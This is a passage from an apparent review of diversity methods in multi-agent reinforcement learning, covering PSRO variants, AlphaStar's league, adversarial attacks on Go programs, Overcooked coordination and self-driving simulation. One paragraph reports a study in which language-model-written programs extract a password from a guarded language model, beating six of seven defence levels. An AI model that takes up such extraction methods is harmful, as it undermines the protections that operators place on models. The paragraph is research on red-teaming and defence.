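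### Why a wider range of scores can mislead

Yao and colleagues object that the earlier methods are mostly designed to widen the gamescape, the set of payoff rows that the population can produce by mixing its policies. The gamescape depends on which opponents are in the payoff table. A policy can also widen it by losing in a new way, so a method that is not carefully tuned may teach players to lose on purpose.

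Their counterexample extends rock-paper-scissors by giving only the first player an improved version of each move. An improved move beats the ordinary move of the same name instead of drawing with it, and otherwise scores the same as the original. Suppose the first player has Scissors, improved Rock and improved Paper, and the opponent's population contains only Rock, Paper and an even mixture of the two. The first player is considering two additions.

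| Addition | Score against Rock | Score against Paper | Wider gamescape? | Best guarantee in the full game |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | – | – | 0.20 |
| Improved Scissors | −1 | 1 | No | 0.33 |
| Half Rock, half improved Rock | 0.5 | −1 | Yes | 0.20 |

Improved Scissors appears redundant because its scores match those of ordinary Scissors. The two differ only against an opponent who plays scissors, and the table doesn't include one yet. The blend of Rock and improved Rock has a new pattern of scores, so a payoff-based measure ranks it above improved Scissors. But the blend is useless, because improved Rock alone does at least as well against every move.

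The method that Yao and colleagues propose, Policy Space Diversity, compares the policies themselves. It considers the policy hull, which is everything that the population can play by mixing its members, and rewards a new policy for its distance from the nearest point:

maximise over π: u(π, σ) + λ · min over πₖ in the hull of E[KL(π(s) ‖ πₖ(s))]

Here u is the payoff against the opponent's mixture σ, and KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the two policies' action probabilities, averaged over the situations that arise under π. Finding the exact nearest point is slow, so the method samples mixtures from the hull and uses the closest. This calculation took about 8 per cent of the running time in the poker test.

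Enlarging the hull never makes population exploitability worse, which is an advantage over enlarging the gamescape. But it doesn't always reduce exploitability, although Yao and colleagues state that each addition does. In their counterexample, the useless blend lies outside the hull because the population has no way to play ordinary Rock. Adding the blend enlarges the hull but leaves the guarantee at 0.20. A policy far from the hull may therefore still be useless, and the method depends on the payoff term to find policies that win.

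The experiments show how much the balance between the two terms affects exploitability. The table gives the final population's exploitability in Leduc poker, a simplified game with a six-card deck, for different diversity weights. Each value is an average over three runs.

| Diversity weight λ | 0 | 0.1 | 0.5 | 1 | 2 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exploitability | 0.590 | 0.403 | 0.356 | 0.398 | 0.412 | 0.664 |

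A moderate weight on the diversity term lowered exploitability by 40 per cent, but the largest weight did worse than no diversity term. In a second game, players choose a point on a plane with seven humps and have to cover all of them to be safe from exploitation. Exploitability in this game was 0.41 with no diversity term, 0.02 with the best weight and 0.08 with the largest weight tested. Yao and colleagues offer no rule for choosing the weight in advance.

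They also played their final agents against those of other methods in Goofspiel, a bidding card game, with eight cards per suit. Their agents won 58 per cent of games against plain PSRO, 64 per cent against rectified PSRO and 63 per cent against a version that trains several best responses in parallel. These are respectable margins, but a player that beats these three opponents could still be easy for another to exploit.

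*Simulation-Free PSRO* (2026) sorts diversity terms into the same two families, behavioural and response diversity. It favours the behavioural family because those terms enlarge the policy hull, which is much the same reason Yao and colleagues give.

### Choosing the policy that helps most

These methods are meant to lower population exploitability, so a designer could use it directly to choose new policies. *Global Policy-Space Response Oracles for Two-Player Zero-Sum Games* (Zhang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) does this. Its method, Global PSRO, trains best responses to several mixtures of the current population, estimates how exploitable the population would be with each response added, and keeps the response that gives the lowest estimate. It also keeps the attacker it trained to make that estimate.

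A theorem about ordinary PSRO supports this. For any rule that chooses the opponent's mixture using only the payoffs among existing policies, and for any number N, there is a game with N strategies in which PSRO with that rule either never reaches an equilibrium or has to add every strategy first. These games are constructed to be difficult, but in some of them a method with access to the full game's payoffs needs to add only a few strategies.

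Zhang and colleagues compared the methods on 13-card Goofspiel, giving each the same number of environment steps. They ran plain PSRO and the method of Yao and colleagues with four rules for weighting the existing policies. The table shows estimated population exploitability early in training (19.2 million steps) and at the end (153.6 million).

| Weighting rule | Plain, early | With diversity, early | Plain, end | With diversity, end |
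|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equilibrium | 0.579 | 0.670 | 0.193 | 0.211 |
| Projected replicator dynamics | 0.667 | 0.739 | 0.366 | 0.309 |
| AlphaRank | 0.459 | 0.599 | 0.178 | 0.160 |
| Equal weights | 0.500 | 0.554 | 0.230 | 0.149 |

The diversity term made all four versions worse early on. By the end, it clearly helped with replicator dynamics and equal weights, but the differences for the other two rules were small compared with the variation across four runs. Global PSRO scored 0.305 early and 0.046 at the end, and the final score is less than a third of the best result in the table. These figures come from trained attackers instead of exact best responses, so the true values may be higher.

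Diversity also had mixed effects in Global PSRO, where encouraging more varied candidates helped most in Leduc poker and gave smaller or inconsistent gains elsewhere. When Zhang and colleagues kept the varied candidates but chose among them at random, performance dropped sharply. Variety gives the method more options, but most of the benefit comes from testing which candidates make the population harder to exploit.

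### AlphaStar's exploiters and varied objectives

*Grandmaster Level in StarCraft II Using Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Vinyals, Babuschkin and colleagues, 2019) describes AlphaStar's training league, the best-known use of a population in a large game. The league had three types of agent. Main agents, the intended product, trained against themselves and the other agents, most often those they struggled against. Main exploiters trained only to beat the current main agents. League exploiters looked for weaknesses that the whole league shared. The league regularly saved frozen copies of its agents as future opponents, and the exploiters could restart from an earlier state to look for new weaknesses.

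An exploiter needs only one narrow trick that beats the main agents, which then keep facing that trick until they can counter it. This is similar to PSRO's use of best responses, although the league trains its agents continuously and doesn't solve for an equilibrium at each step.

The league also drew variety from recorded human games. In many training games, an agent received a target from one of these, such as an order for constructing buildings, and earned extra reward for following it. This is a form of reward-conditioned policy, but the extra reward depended on a sampled human strategy rather than on random weights for a list of features.

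Vinyals and colleagues tested the exploiters and the human-derived targets in separate ablations, smaller experiments that leave out one part of the system at a time. Leagues with exploiters produced better results than leagues of main agents alone, and agents with the human-derived targets were stronger than agents without them. The second result, however, is about imitating good human strategies as much as about variety. Perez Nieves and colleagues also conclude from the project that correcting an agent's weaknesses mattered more than building on its strengths, whereas rectified PSRO focuses on strengths.

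AlphaStar's final agents ranked above 99.8 per cent of active human players. This is strong evidence of skill against people, but it doesn't establish how exploitable AlphaStar was, because those players had not spent months training to beat one fixed agent.

*Learning to Play Air Hockey with Model-Based Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Orsula, 2024), a smaller project, varied the reward more directly by training robot players with three hand-chosen sets of reward weights on the same three events.

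| Style | Score a goal | Concede a goal | Commit a fault |
|---|---|---|---|
| Balanced | 2/3 | −1 | −1/3 |
| Aggressive | 1 | −1 | −1/3 |
| Defensive | 0 | −1 | −1/3 |

Orsula saved eight versions of each player during training and used them, along with the competition's standard opponent, as the first opponents for a new balanced agent. The final entry also switched styles during a match, attacking when behind and defending when well ahead.

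The robustness experiment tested self-play, not the variety of rewards. An agent trained only against the standard opponent beat it by an average of 14.5 goals to 0.1, while an agent trained with self-play beat it by only 6.1 to 0.2. But when the two agents met, the first lost by 0.7 to 14.3, because training against one opponent had taught it little beyond how to beat that opponent. Orsula did not train a comparison agent whose opponents all shared one reward, so the contribution of the three styles is unknown.

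Tang and colleagues used random rewards to produce opponents for their adaptive Agar.io agents, but none of the test opponents had trained specifically to beat those agents.

### A diverse chess team

*Diversifying AI* (2023) studies variety in AlphaZero, a chess program that learned by self-play. It trains one network to play as a team of players, with a label as input to identify each player. It rewards the players for behaving differently, which is closer to DIAYN and DOMiNO than to reward randomisation. In each position, a planning method selects the player whose analysis looks most promising.

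The team of players solved twice as many of the hardest puzzles as ordinary AlphaZero. The players also specialised in different openings, and choosing a player for each opening raised the team's strength by about 50 Elo points. On the Elo scale, which is used to rate chess players, a 50-point lead means an expected score of about 57 per cent.

These results show the value of having several policies to choose from. A single player consistently misjudges some of the puzzle positions, which another player may judge correctly. But neither puzzles nor Elo ratings measure exploitability. A team can score better on average even if all its members share a weakness that an opponent could learn to exploit.

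### Go programs and the attackers that beat them

Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2023) showed in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* how large such a weakness can be. They trained an attacker solely to beat a fixed version of KataGo, a Go program trained mainly by self-play that plays far better than any human. The attacker won more than 97 per cent of games against KataGo at superhuman settings.

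The attacker was not a strong Go player. Human amateurs could beat it easily, and KataGo beats those amateurs, yet the attacker beats KataGo, so the three form a cycle like rock, paper and scissors. The attacker won by leading KataGo into positions that KataGo badly misjudged. The attack also worked to some extent against other leading Go programs that the attacker had not trained against, and a human expert learned the approach and won with it unaided.

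Self-play had evidently not produced opponents that reached these positions and punished the mistake. An obvious response is to add such opponents to the training, as AlphaStar's league did. Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024) tested this and two other defences in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*

- One version of KataGo trained on positions that people had constructed to illustrate the weakness.
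- Another went through repeated rounds in which a new attacker trained against the program and the program then trained against the attacker.
- A third program used a different type of neural network, in case the weakness came from the original design.

Some of the defences worked well against the old attacks. Tseng and colleagues then trained a new attacker against each defended program, and these attackers won roughly 80 to 90 per cent of their games. Most of the reliable new attacks were variations on the original one, so the programs had learned to recognise particular examples of the weakness without correcting the underlying misjudgement.

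The repeated rounds are the closest of these defences to PSRO, and they show why its guarantee may not hold in practice. The guarantee assumes exact best responses and enough iterations to cover the game, but in Go, each attacker takes a lot of computing to train and exposes only one way of exploiting the weakness. Tseng and colleagues identify two main gaps, a lack of diversity in training and the failure of defences to generalise from the attacks they have seen. They didn't test whether a deliberately varied set of attackers would have done better, and none of the programs trained on randomised rewards.

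### Policies written by language models

In *Code-Space Response Oracles* (2026), a language model carries out step 3 of PSRO by writing a program to beat the current mixture. The best version had a population exploitability of 25.2 in repeated rock-paper-scissors, with a spread of 20.3 over five runs. The equilibrium mixture often puts most of its weight on the latest successful program, which leads the model to write a program that targets that one opponent and fails against the others.

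The same work also shows that a player can be hard to exploit and still perform poorly overall. One older learning agent had an exploitability of just 8.6 but won almost nothing from the other players, so its combined score was below that of a bot playing at random. Similarly, the equilibrium strategy in rock-paper-scissors cannot be exploited, but it earns an average of zero even against an opponent who always plays rock.

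Dharna, Lu and Clune (*Foundation Model Self-Play*, 2025) use a language model to write programs for both sides of a contest, and compare several ways of deciding what to write next. The vanilla version keeps one program per side and tries to improve it. Novelty search keeps every program the model classifies as new, however badly it plays. The quality-diversity version works like MAP-Elites without a fixed map: it keeps a program if it is new, and otherwise only if it beats the most similar program in the collection. A control version asks for new programs without giving the model the previous programs' results.

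One of their tests was a pursuit game called Car Tag, in which a fast car with a wide turning circle chases a slower but more agile target. Each method produced 250 programs per side. The quality-diversity version had the best combined score for variety and quality, and its programs included search algorithms, methods for predicting the opponent's path and simple rules of thumb. In a tournament between the best programs from each method, only quality-diversity had strong players on both sides. However, the vanilla version produced the highest-rated evader, the control also produced good pursuers, and the differences were not statistically significant. Dharna and colleagues suggest that the language model already contained a lot of knowledge about this kind of problem, which would have reduced the need for variety.

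The second test was a game in which one program tries to get a password from a language model and another tries to protect the password. All three search methods found attackers that beat each of the first six levels of defence, while the control failed completely at the fifth and sixth. None of the methods beat the seventh level, which combines the protections of earlier levels. Their populations included specialists against each protection, but no single attacker could get past all of them at once. A varied population was therefore not enough without a way to combine its members' skills.

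Dharna and colleagues also used the methods to write defenders. Every method, including the control, stopped all 18 attackers within ten rounds. The defenders also had to answer harmless questions correctly, so they could not win by refusing everything. However, the attackers were chosen beforehand and did not adapt to the new defences. The Go programs also stopped attacks they had trained on, but lost once new attackers trained against them.

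## Do partners with random preferences prepare an agent for strangers?

In Overcooked, a simplified version of a popular video game, two cooks share a small grid kitchen. They fill a pot with three onions, wait for the soup to cook, pour it into a dish and carry it to a serving counter. Both earn the same reward for each delivery. In *Robust and Diverse Multi-Agent Learning via Rational Policy Gradient*, Lauffer, Shah and colleagues (2025) took a policy that scored 240 in one such kitchen when it played with a copy of itself. They then searched for a sensible partner it would struggle with, and found one with which it scored 4.6. The policy relied on both cooks moving clockwise around each other, but the partner moved anticlockwise, so each kept waiting for the other to get out of the way.

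### How private conventions form

Moving clockwise is a convention, like the couple's choice between opera and football, because anticlockwise would have worked just as well if both cooks had learned it. More self-play doesn't help, because neither player in a cooperative game gains by leaving a convention that already works, so they stop encountering anything new (Jha, Carvalho and colleagues, 2025, *Cross-environment Cooperation Enables Zero-shot Multi-agent Coordination*). In a zero-sum game, an opponent who exploits a habit forces the player to change it.

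### Populations that share one reward

The usual remedy is to build a pool of varied partners, then train a new agent to play well with all of them. *Learning Zero-Shot Cooperation with Humans, Assuming Humans Are Biased* (Yu, Gao and colleagues, 2023) compares three ways of building the pool.

Fictitious Co-Play (FCP) runs self-play from several random starting points and keeps the final policy from each run along with two earlier versions. The different starts supply different conventions, and the earlier versions stand in for less skilled players. Maximum-entropy population training (MEP) adds a bonus for the entropy of the population as a whole, so the policies gain by spreading out over the available actions. Trajectory diversity adds a bonus for the Jensen–Shannon divergence between the policies. For a choice in a single state, this is

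JSD = H(average of the policies) − average of H(πᵢ)

where H is entropy. If two policies always choose opposite actions, their average is an even split with an entropy of 0.69, while each policy has an entropy of zero, so the divergence is 0.69. Identical policies score zero, however random they are.

All three methods train every partner to maximise the game's score, but a human partner may want something else. In a kitchen called Distant Tomato, onion soup and tomato soup earn the same reward, but fetching tomatoes takes much more walking. Every policy in the FCP pool learned to make only onion soup. When the final agent met a partner who preferred tomatoes, it put onions in the partner's half-filled pot, making a mixed soup that earned no reward.

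### Hidden-utility self-play

Yu and colleagues therefore give the partners random preferences. Their method, hidden-utility self-play (HSP), works as follows.

1. List the events that a player might care about, such as picking up a dish, leaving an onion on the counter, putting a tomato in a pot or delivering a soup. Draw a weight for each event at random from a set of allowed values.
2. Train two policies together. The partner maximises the weighted sum of events, w·φ, while the other policy maximises the game's score without seeing the partner's reward.
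3. Keep the partner, and repeat with new weights.
4. Remove partners that behave much like others in the pool.
5. Train the final agent on the game's score, with a partner drawn at random from the pool in each game.

RPG also trains policies on random event weights, but it selects the pair that scores best in the original game. HSP keeps partners that play the original game badly, since people may play it badly too. In HSP's last step, Yu and colleagues give the partner's identity to the critic but not to the agent, a technique they take from RPG's adaptive agents.

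A theorem supports the idea by showing that, for any fixed policy a person might follow, some hidden reward makes that policy part of an equilibrium. The proof adds an entropy bonus to the objective, so that the probability of each action rises exponentially with its value, and then derives a reward that would produce the person's action probabilities. That reward may need a separate value for every action in every state, whereas HSP searches only rewards that are weighted sums of a few events. The theorem also doesn't cover people who adapt their behaviour to the agent.

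The filter in step 4 deals with the duplicates that random weights tend to produce. It records how often each event occurs in games with each partner, and measures the variety of a set S as

ED(S) = Σ over pairs i, j in S of Σₖ cₖ |nᵢₖ − nⱼₖ|

where nᵢₖ is the average count of event k with partner i, and cₖ stops common events from dominating. Starting with one random partner, it repeatedly adds the one that raises this total the most. Suppose the first partner's games average 12 onions placed in pots and 1 dish picked up. With equal weights, a candidate with counts of 11 and 1 adds a difference of 1, while one with counts of 2 and 5 adds 14, so the filter takes the second.

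Yu and colleagues used a pool of 36 partners. Half had random preferences and were filtered from 36 candidates, and half were MEP policies trained on the game's score. Without the MEP half, the agent did worse in Counter Circuit, the most complicated of the three onion-only kitchens, probably because the list of events doesn't include the direction a cook walks, so random weights can't directly vary that kind of convention. Skipping the filter made the pool larger but lowered scores in two of the three kitchens, perhaps because the agent then spent more of its training on near-identical partners.

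### Scripted partners and people

When paired with models trained to imitate recorded human players, HSP did slightly better than the other methods in one kitchen and about as well as the best of them in two others. Yu and colleagues argue that these models cover only a narrow part of what people do, so they also wrote scripts for partners with strong preferences and checked that none matched a policy in the HSP pool. The table gives the average score for five of the ten combinations of script and kitchen.

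| Kitchen and script | FCP | MEP | Trajectory diversity | HSP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Distant Tomato: always puts tomatoes in pots | 15.6 | 20.1 | 23.3 | 277.9 |
| Distant Tomato: the same half the time, otherwise delivers | 177.9 | 180.4 | 164.8 | 234.6 |
| Counter Circuit: leaves onions on counters | 63.7 | 88.9 | 82.0 | 107.5 |
| Coordination Ring: leaves onions on counters | 109.1 | 124.0 | 116.9 | 121.2 |
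| Many Orders: tomatoes half the time, otherwise delivers | 329.1 | 328.1 | 295.7 | 324.5 |

HSP scored highest, or within five points of the highest, in all ten cases. Its largest gain came where the other pools lacked the partner's preference. However, the scripted actions, such as placing tomatoes and leaving onions on counters, are also on the list of events that HSP reweights. The test partners were therefore new policies, but with the kind of preferences the designers had anticipated.

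Tests with people don't have this weakness. Yu and colleagues divided 60 volunteers among five kitchens. The volunteers first played freely and ranked the agents by helpfulness, and they clearly preferred HSP. They then tried to score as highly as possible. In two of the onion-only kitchens, all the methods scored about the same, and in Counter Circuit, HSP did significantly better. In Many Orders, which has three pots and three recipes, games averaged 383 points with HSP and 324 with the next best method. The HSP agent collected 5.6 soups per game from the middle pot, which the other agents mostly ignored. In Distant Tomato, only the HSP agent ever correctly added tomatoes to a pot that a player had begun to fill with them. With people who preferred onions, it scored about as well as the others.

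The gains therefore carry over to people, mainly in kitchens that allow several ways of playing. The size of the gains is uncertain because there were only about a dozen volunteers per kitchen.

### Which random rewards to train on

In *Zero Shot Coordination for Sparse Reward Tasks with Diverse Reward Shapings*, Powell, Yu and Tokekar (2026) consider partners that share the agent's goal but were trained with different shaping rewards, which designers add because rewards for reaching the goal are too rare to learn from alone. For example, two companies' robots may both aim to deliver soup, but one may have learned with a large bonus for picking up dishes and the other with a bonus for staying near the pot.

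Powell and colleagues use six such hints, each with a weight between 0 and 10, and compare four ways of choosing ten sets of weights.

- Random selection draws every weight independently.
- A stratified grid divides each weight's range into ten equal parts and uses each part exactly once.
- A surrogate network learns from 41 earlier training runs to predict the final score from the weights, then picks the best of 1,000 random candidates.
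- A language model sees the same 41 runs and proposes ten sets that should be both varied and good.

For each of the ten sets, they train a population with the trajectory diversity method, along with one agent that learns to play well with every member. The ten agents then vote on every action. The test partners learned by ordinary reinforcement learning with random weights on the same six hints. The table shows the average score from the game's own reward, without the hints. Coverage is the share of each weight's range that the ten sets span, averaged over the weights and kitchens.

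| Training rewards | Coverage | Random3 | Random0_Medium | Unident_S |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stratified grid | 97% | 131.4 | 58.7 | 69.7 |
| Surrogate network | 63% | 123.2 | 59.3 | 78.5 |
| Language model | 83% | 104.1 | 47.1 | 72.5 |
| Random | 92% | 85.6 | 49.3 | 54.2 |
| Same reward, ten agents voting | – | 67.4 | 36.2 | 35.8 |
| Same reward, one agent | – | 20.6 | 15.0 | 22.5 |
| HSP, one agent | – | 26.8 | 14.8 | 24.9 |

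Much of the improvement comes from voting, which more than triples the score in Random3 without changing the reward. Random rewards add another 27 to 51 per cent, and the best selection method in each kitchen adds 64 to 119 per cent.

Coverage does not predict performance. Random selection covers almost as much as the grid but does much worse, while the surrogate network covers the least and is best in two of the three kitchens. Random selection's poor result is more surprising because the test partners also had random weights, so it matched the test most closely. It probably did worse because some of its draws were bad. In Random3, three of the ten random rewards produced agents that played very badly, and each still had a vote. Another ten draws might have done better.

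HSP's scores are low, but Powell and colleagues did not give it a voting ensemble, so the fair comparison is with the single agent trained on one reward. Those two agents' confidence intervals overlap in all three kitchens. HSP therefore has little or no advantage with partners that differ only in how they learned the same task, although it has a large one with partners that favour tomatoes.

### Partners that learn to block the task

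Another way to find different conventions is to reward incompatibility. Adversarial diversity trains policies that score well with copies of themselves and badly with each other:

maximise J(πᵢ, πᵢ) − λ J(πᵢ, πⱼ)

where λ sets how much a low score with the other policy is worth. The aim is to find conventions that clash, such as clockwise and anticlockwise. But a policy can also lower the second term by recognising a stranger and refusing to cooperate.

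Lauffer and colleagues call this self-sabotage and found it in the same small kitchen as the anticlockwise partner. Agents trained by adversarial diversity scored 240 with themselves and 1.25 with each other. Agents trained by CoMeDi, a later method designed to prevent the problem, scored 220 and 2. When they met a stranger, the agents simply stood in front of the plate dispenser, even though these scores make them look highly diverse. An agent that trains with such partners learns nothing useful, because no response can earn a good score.

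Lauffer and colleagues propose requiring every policy to be a best response to at least one possible partner. Suppose two players each earn 1 if both choose A or both choose B, and 0 if they differ, but the second player can also choose E, in which case both lose 1. A second player trained only to hurt the first will always choose E. The proposed requirement rules out E because A and B always earn more. The second player can still choose B against someone who always chooses A, so the first player learns not to rely on A.

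Rational Policy Gradient enforces the rule indirectly. Each agent tries only to raise its own reward, but it trains with a private partner called the manipulator. The manipulator calculates how its own behaviour will change the agent's next learning step, and uses this to steer the agent towards policies that clash with those of the other agents. After training, the designer discards the manipulators.

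With this change, the agents scored 240 both with themselves and with each other. Lauffer and colleagues conclude that the kitchen contains very little genuine diversity. That is hard to reconcile with the anticlockwise partner they found in the same kitchen. Perhaps the agents had learned to cope with either direction, since this method trains them together and exposes their weaknesses. In a kitchen where one cook must pass onions to the other, agents trained this way adapted to almost any partner, while self-play agents often scored close to zero with agents trained by other methods.

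In theory, the rule can allow a policy that blocks the dispenser. If some partner can hold the score at zero whatever anyone else does, every policy is a best response to that partner. The algorithm is less vulnerable to this problem, because an agent that always earns zero gets no reward for learning to block.

Removing sabotage also does not guarantee robustness. Lauffer and colleagues tested agents in a coin-collecting game where neither player can see the other's position. Their attacker looked for partners with whom the tested agent does badly but another agent does well. Self-play agents' scores fell from 0.98 to 0.16, and those of agents from the repaired version of adversarial diversity fell from 0.98 to 0.25. Agents that had trained against this kind of attack, with the rule in force, fell only from 0.93 to 0.84.

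### Random loyalties

In Overcooked both players share a score. Where their interests partly conflict, an agent also has to decide whether to cooperate at all. Baker (2020), in *Emergent Reciprocity and Team Formation from Randomized Uncertain Social Preferences*, randomises how much agents care about each other. In each episode, agent i receives

r̃ᵢ = Σⱼ Tᵢⱼ rⱼ

where rⱼ is agent j's ordinary reward and T is a matrix of preferences. To draw T, Baker first divides the agents into random groups, which can have a single member. Within each group, he draws every entry between 0 and 1 and scales each row to add up to one. Entries between groups are zero.

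Each agent sees its own noisy copy of the whole matrix and knows how noisy each entry is. The noise level varies independently between agents and entries, so one agent may be nearly certain of a friendship that the other can only guess at. Agents that don't know who their friends are have to judge by how other agents behave.

Baker tested this on a repeated prisoner's dilemma. Two players who cooperate get 2 each, two who defect get nothing, and a player who defects against a cooperator gets 4 while the cooperator loses 2. In a single round, a player who puts weight α on its own reward and 1 − α on the other's prefers to cooperate when α is below 2/3, whatever the other player does. If the two share a group, the random draw puts α below 2/3 three times in four. Training therefore includes many partners with a motive to cooperate and many without one.

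Baker tested the agents in the original selfish game, without preferences or noise. Agents trained without random preferences always defected. Agents trained with them cooperated with each other and defected more often against a player who always defected than against one who always cooperated, so they had learned reciprocity. Reciprocity was more stable when training included noise, and it never emerged when agents shared rewards almost equally and saw the matrix without noise.

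Other results were weaker. In a three-player version, agents learned to treat a new opponent according to how it had treated others, but only if training had included noise. When tested on whether they would trust a former partner over a known defector, agents did so up to 60 percentage points more often in some runs, but far from perfectly. In a survival game with food for two of the three players, a single agent accounted for up to 90 per cent of deaths. Baker counts this as team formation, because two agents had learned to keep the third away from the food. Agents with fixed teams still earned more, so training had not found the best available alliance.

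### Partners made by a different procedure

Researchers often test an agent with new partners made by the same procedure as its training partners. *Adaptive Human-AI Coordination via Hierarchical Action Disentanglement* (2026), for instance, trains with 16 varied self-play partners and tests with a separate population made the same way. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *ZSC-Eval*, object that such partners are too similar to the training ones to show how well an agent will work with real strangers.

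In their benchmark, ZSC-Eval, Wang and colleagues make test partners by giving random reward weights to events in the game. They add these rewards to the game's own reward to discourage sabotage, and limit how many events can have a weight. They then choose partners that need different responses, since two partners can behave differently and still need the same help. To do this, they train an approximate best response to each candidate, count the events in its games, and pick a set of partners whose best responses have a similarity matrix with a large determinant. With two partners and counts scaled to length 1, the determinant is 0 if the best responses are identical and 1 if they have no events in common. Finally, for each partner, they compare the tested agent's score to the best response's score. A score of 60 is poor if the best response scores 200 with the same partner, but good if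 it scores 65.

This is a demanding test for FCP or MEP, whose training partners all maximise the game's score. It is a much less independent test for HSP, whose training partners, like the test partners, come from random event weights, and for later work that uses the same method, such as *Partially Observable Zero-shot coordination by Predicting Intention of Partner* (2026). HSP's results with people are still the best evidence that its gains hold when the test procedure changes, though the comparison by Powell and colleagues is the strongest sign that they may not.

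Averages can also hide complete failures. *PopGen* (2026) reports each agent's score with its worst held-out partner, which was zero in Overcooked for both self-play and FCP. Nearly all the partners in their pools had learned to fetch onions. With *PopGen*'s own method, larger populations were more diverse and raised the worst-partner score.

### Varied kitchens instead of varied partners

Jha and colleagues vary the kitchen instead of the partner. Their method, cross-environment cooperation (CEC), trains one agent by self-play in randomly generated kitchens, of which there are up to 10¹⁷. An agent that always works in the same kitchen can memorise a route, such as walking to the third square from the left, but an agent that gets a new kitchen every time has to learn what the task requires and how to stay out of its partner's way.

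CEC agents from separate runs worked together better in the five standard kitchens, where they had never trained, than FCP agents that had trained there for the same number of steps. In 100 new kitchens, FCP scored zero. Runs of one method could score well together just because they had all found the same convention, so Jha and colleagues also paired agents from different methods, and CEC did better in that comparison too.

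They then had 80 people play in two of the standard kitchens. CEC scored significantly higher than FCP but lower than E3T, a self-play method that adds randomness to the partner's actions and trains the agent to predict them. But people rated CEC as more adaptable and less frustrating than E3T, and it collided with them least often. Jha and colleagues suggest that adapting to a person's poor strategy can lower the score, so scores and people's ratings may conflict.

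Training in varied kitchens does not remove conventions entirely. *Unifying Partner and Environment Diversity to Improve Human-AI Coordination* (Zhang, Liang and colleagues, 2026) tested CEC in a game where two agents must meet at one of two goals. CEC agents coped with new goal positions but did much worse with a new partner. The paper's method trains several CEC agents, keeps early, middle and late versions of each, and trains a final agent with all of them in varied environments. The final agent also learns to predict what will happen next, which requires it to anticipate its partner. When both the partner and the goal positions were new, CEC scored about half as much as this method. In a study with 73 people, the paper's method scored higher than CEC, FCP, MEP and CoMeDi in both kitchens tested, and participants rated it the most adaptable.

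The pool behind that result was not unusually diverse. Zhang and colleagues measured the Jensen–Shannon divergence of each method's partners in the five standard kitchens. It averaged 0.30 for their own pool, 0.31 for FCP, 0.34 for MEP and 0.43 for CoMeDi. CoMeDi's higher figure may partly reflect the kind of sabotage that Lauffer and colleagues saw.

Neither study of varied kitchens included HSP among its baselines. The partners in the combined method differ in their random starting points and amount of training, but all of them are rewarded for delivering soup, so a partner that always uses tomatoes could still be unfamiliar to the final agent.

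## What has random reward weighting done for self-driving agents?

A driver has to coordinate with strangers, and a wrong guess about who will give way can cause a crash. In *Robust Autonomy Emerges from Self-Play*, Cusumano-Towner, Hafner and colleagues (2025) trained simulated drivers by self-play and gave each one its own random reward weights. Their simulator, GIGAFLOW, runs 38,400 worlds at once, each with up to 150 road users. A full training run covers 1.6 billion kilometres, or about 9,500 years of driving, and takes less than ten days on one machine with eight graphics processors. At the quoted cost of under $5 per million kilometres, a full run costs less than $8,000.

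### One network, many kinds of driver

A single network controls everyone on the road. At the start of each episode, driver i draws weights wᵢ, and the network chooses the driver's actions from

π(aᵢ | oᵢ, wᵢ)

where oᵢ is what the driver can observe. This is a reward-conditioned policy, but here many copies with different weights meet in the same traffic. Some drive cautiously, others tend to run red lights, and a few will drive against the flow. Each driver observes the position and speed of nearby vehicles but not their destinations or weights, so it has to be ready for a car that doesn't stop when it should.

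The table lists the parts of the reward that vary, with the settings that Cusumano-Towner and colleagues later used in a long safety test.

| Part of the reward | Range in training | Setting in the safety test |
|---|---|---|
| Distance that counts as reaching a goal (worth 1) | 2 to 12 m | 10 m |
| Collision penalty, on top of 0.1 × speed in m/s | 0 to 3 | 3 |
| Penalty for leaving the road | 0 to 3 | 3 |
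| Penalty for harsh acceleration, braking or turning | 0 to 0.1 | 0.05 |
| Weight on facing the right way along the lane | 0.00025 to 0.025 | 0.025 |
| How much the wrong-way penalty grows with speed | 0 to 1 | 1 |
| Weight on keeping to the preferred position in the lane | 0.00025 to 0.0075 | 0.0038 |
| Preferred position, relative to the lane's centre | −0.5 to 0.5 m | 0 m |
| Penalty for reversing | 0.00025 to 0.0075 | 0.005 |
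| Penalty for crossing a stop line at a red light | 0 to 1 | 1 |

A small bonus for moving forward and a small charge for time on the move stay fixed.

The penalty for a crash at 10 metres per second ranges from 1 for the most careless driver to 4 for the most careful. Reaching a goal earns 1. The red-light penalty can be zero, but few drivers gain much by running a light. The longest red light in training lasts ten seconds, and waiting that long lowers the discounted value of one goal by only about 3 per cent. Roughly, then, a driver with one goal left should run the light only if its red-light weight is below about 0.03. Most draws therefore lead to the same decision, which is to wait, just as most draws for the delivery robot repeated a policy already found.

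Preferred lane position and goal distance, which change the features instead of their weights, had the most visible effects. Cusumano-Towner and colleagues drove the same scenarios with 200 random draws, grouped the resulting paths and measured how well each number explained the groups. Preferred lane position explained them best, followed by goal distance. The collision weight was not among the top six, perhaps because it matters mainly in rare moments of danger.

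Hidden-utility self-play trains its partners and its final agent as separate policies, whereas GIGAFLOW uses one network for both. After training, the designer sets the reward weights for a careful driver and gets a policy that has trained among careless ones. The drawback is that the network must also learn to drive carelessly.

### Benchmark results

Cusumano-Towner and colleagues tested one policy on three driving benchmarks without any further training.

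| Benchmark | Main ingredients of the score | GIGAFLOW | Best earlier result |
|---|---|---|---|
| CARLA, average of three sets of routes | Route completed, reduced for each infraction | 94.7 | 88.3 |
| nuPlan Val14 | Safety, progress and comfort | 93.8 | 92.2 |
| Waymax | Progress, multiplied by the share of drives without a crash or leaving the road | 99.2 | 94.3 |

Designers had built or trained each of the earlier systems for one benchmark. On Waymax, GIGAFLOW's driver collided in 0.43 per cent of 44,097 scenarios, while the best earlier policy collided in 4.59 per cent. Cusumano-Towner and colleagues watched all 187 collisions and judged that only five were both avoidable and their driver's fault. They also devised the combined Waymax score, because the benchmark doesn't have one.

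GIGAFLOW trains its policy on distorted versions of eight maps from CARLA, so the roads in the CARLA benchmark were probably partly familiar to it. The nuPlan and Waymax scenarios start from recordings of real traffic, but a rule-based program, the Intelligent Driver Model (IDM), then controls the other cars, mainly by keeping them a safe distance from the vehicle in front. The results are good evidence that the policy can handle new roads and a type of driver it never trained with, but they don't show how it would drive among people who react to it.

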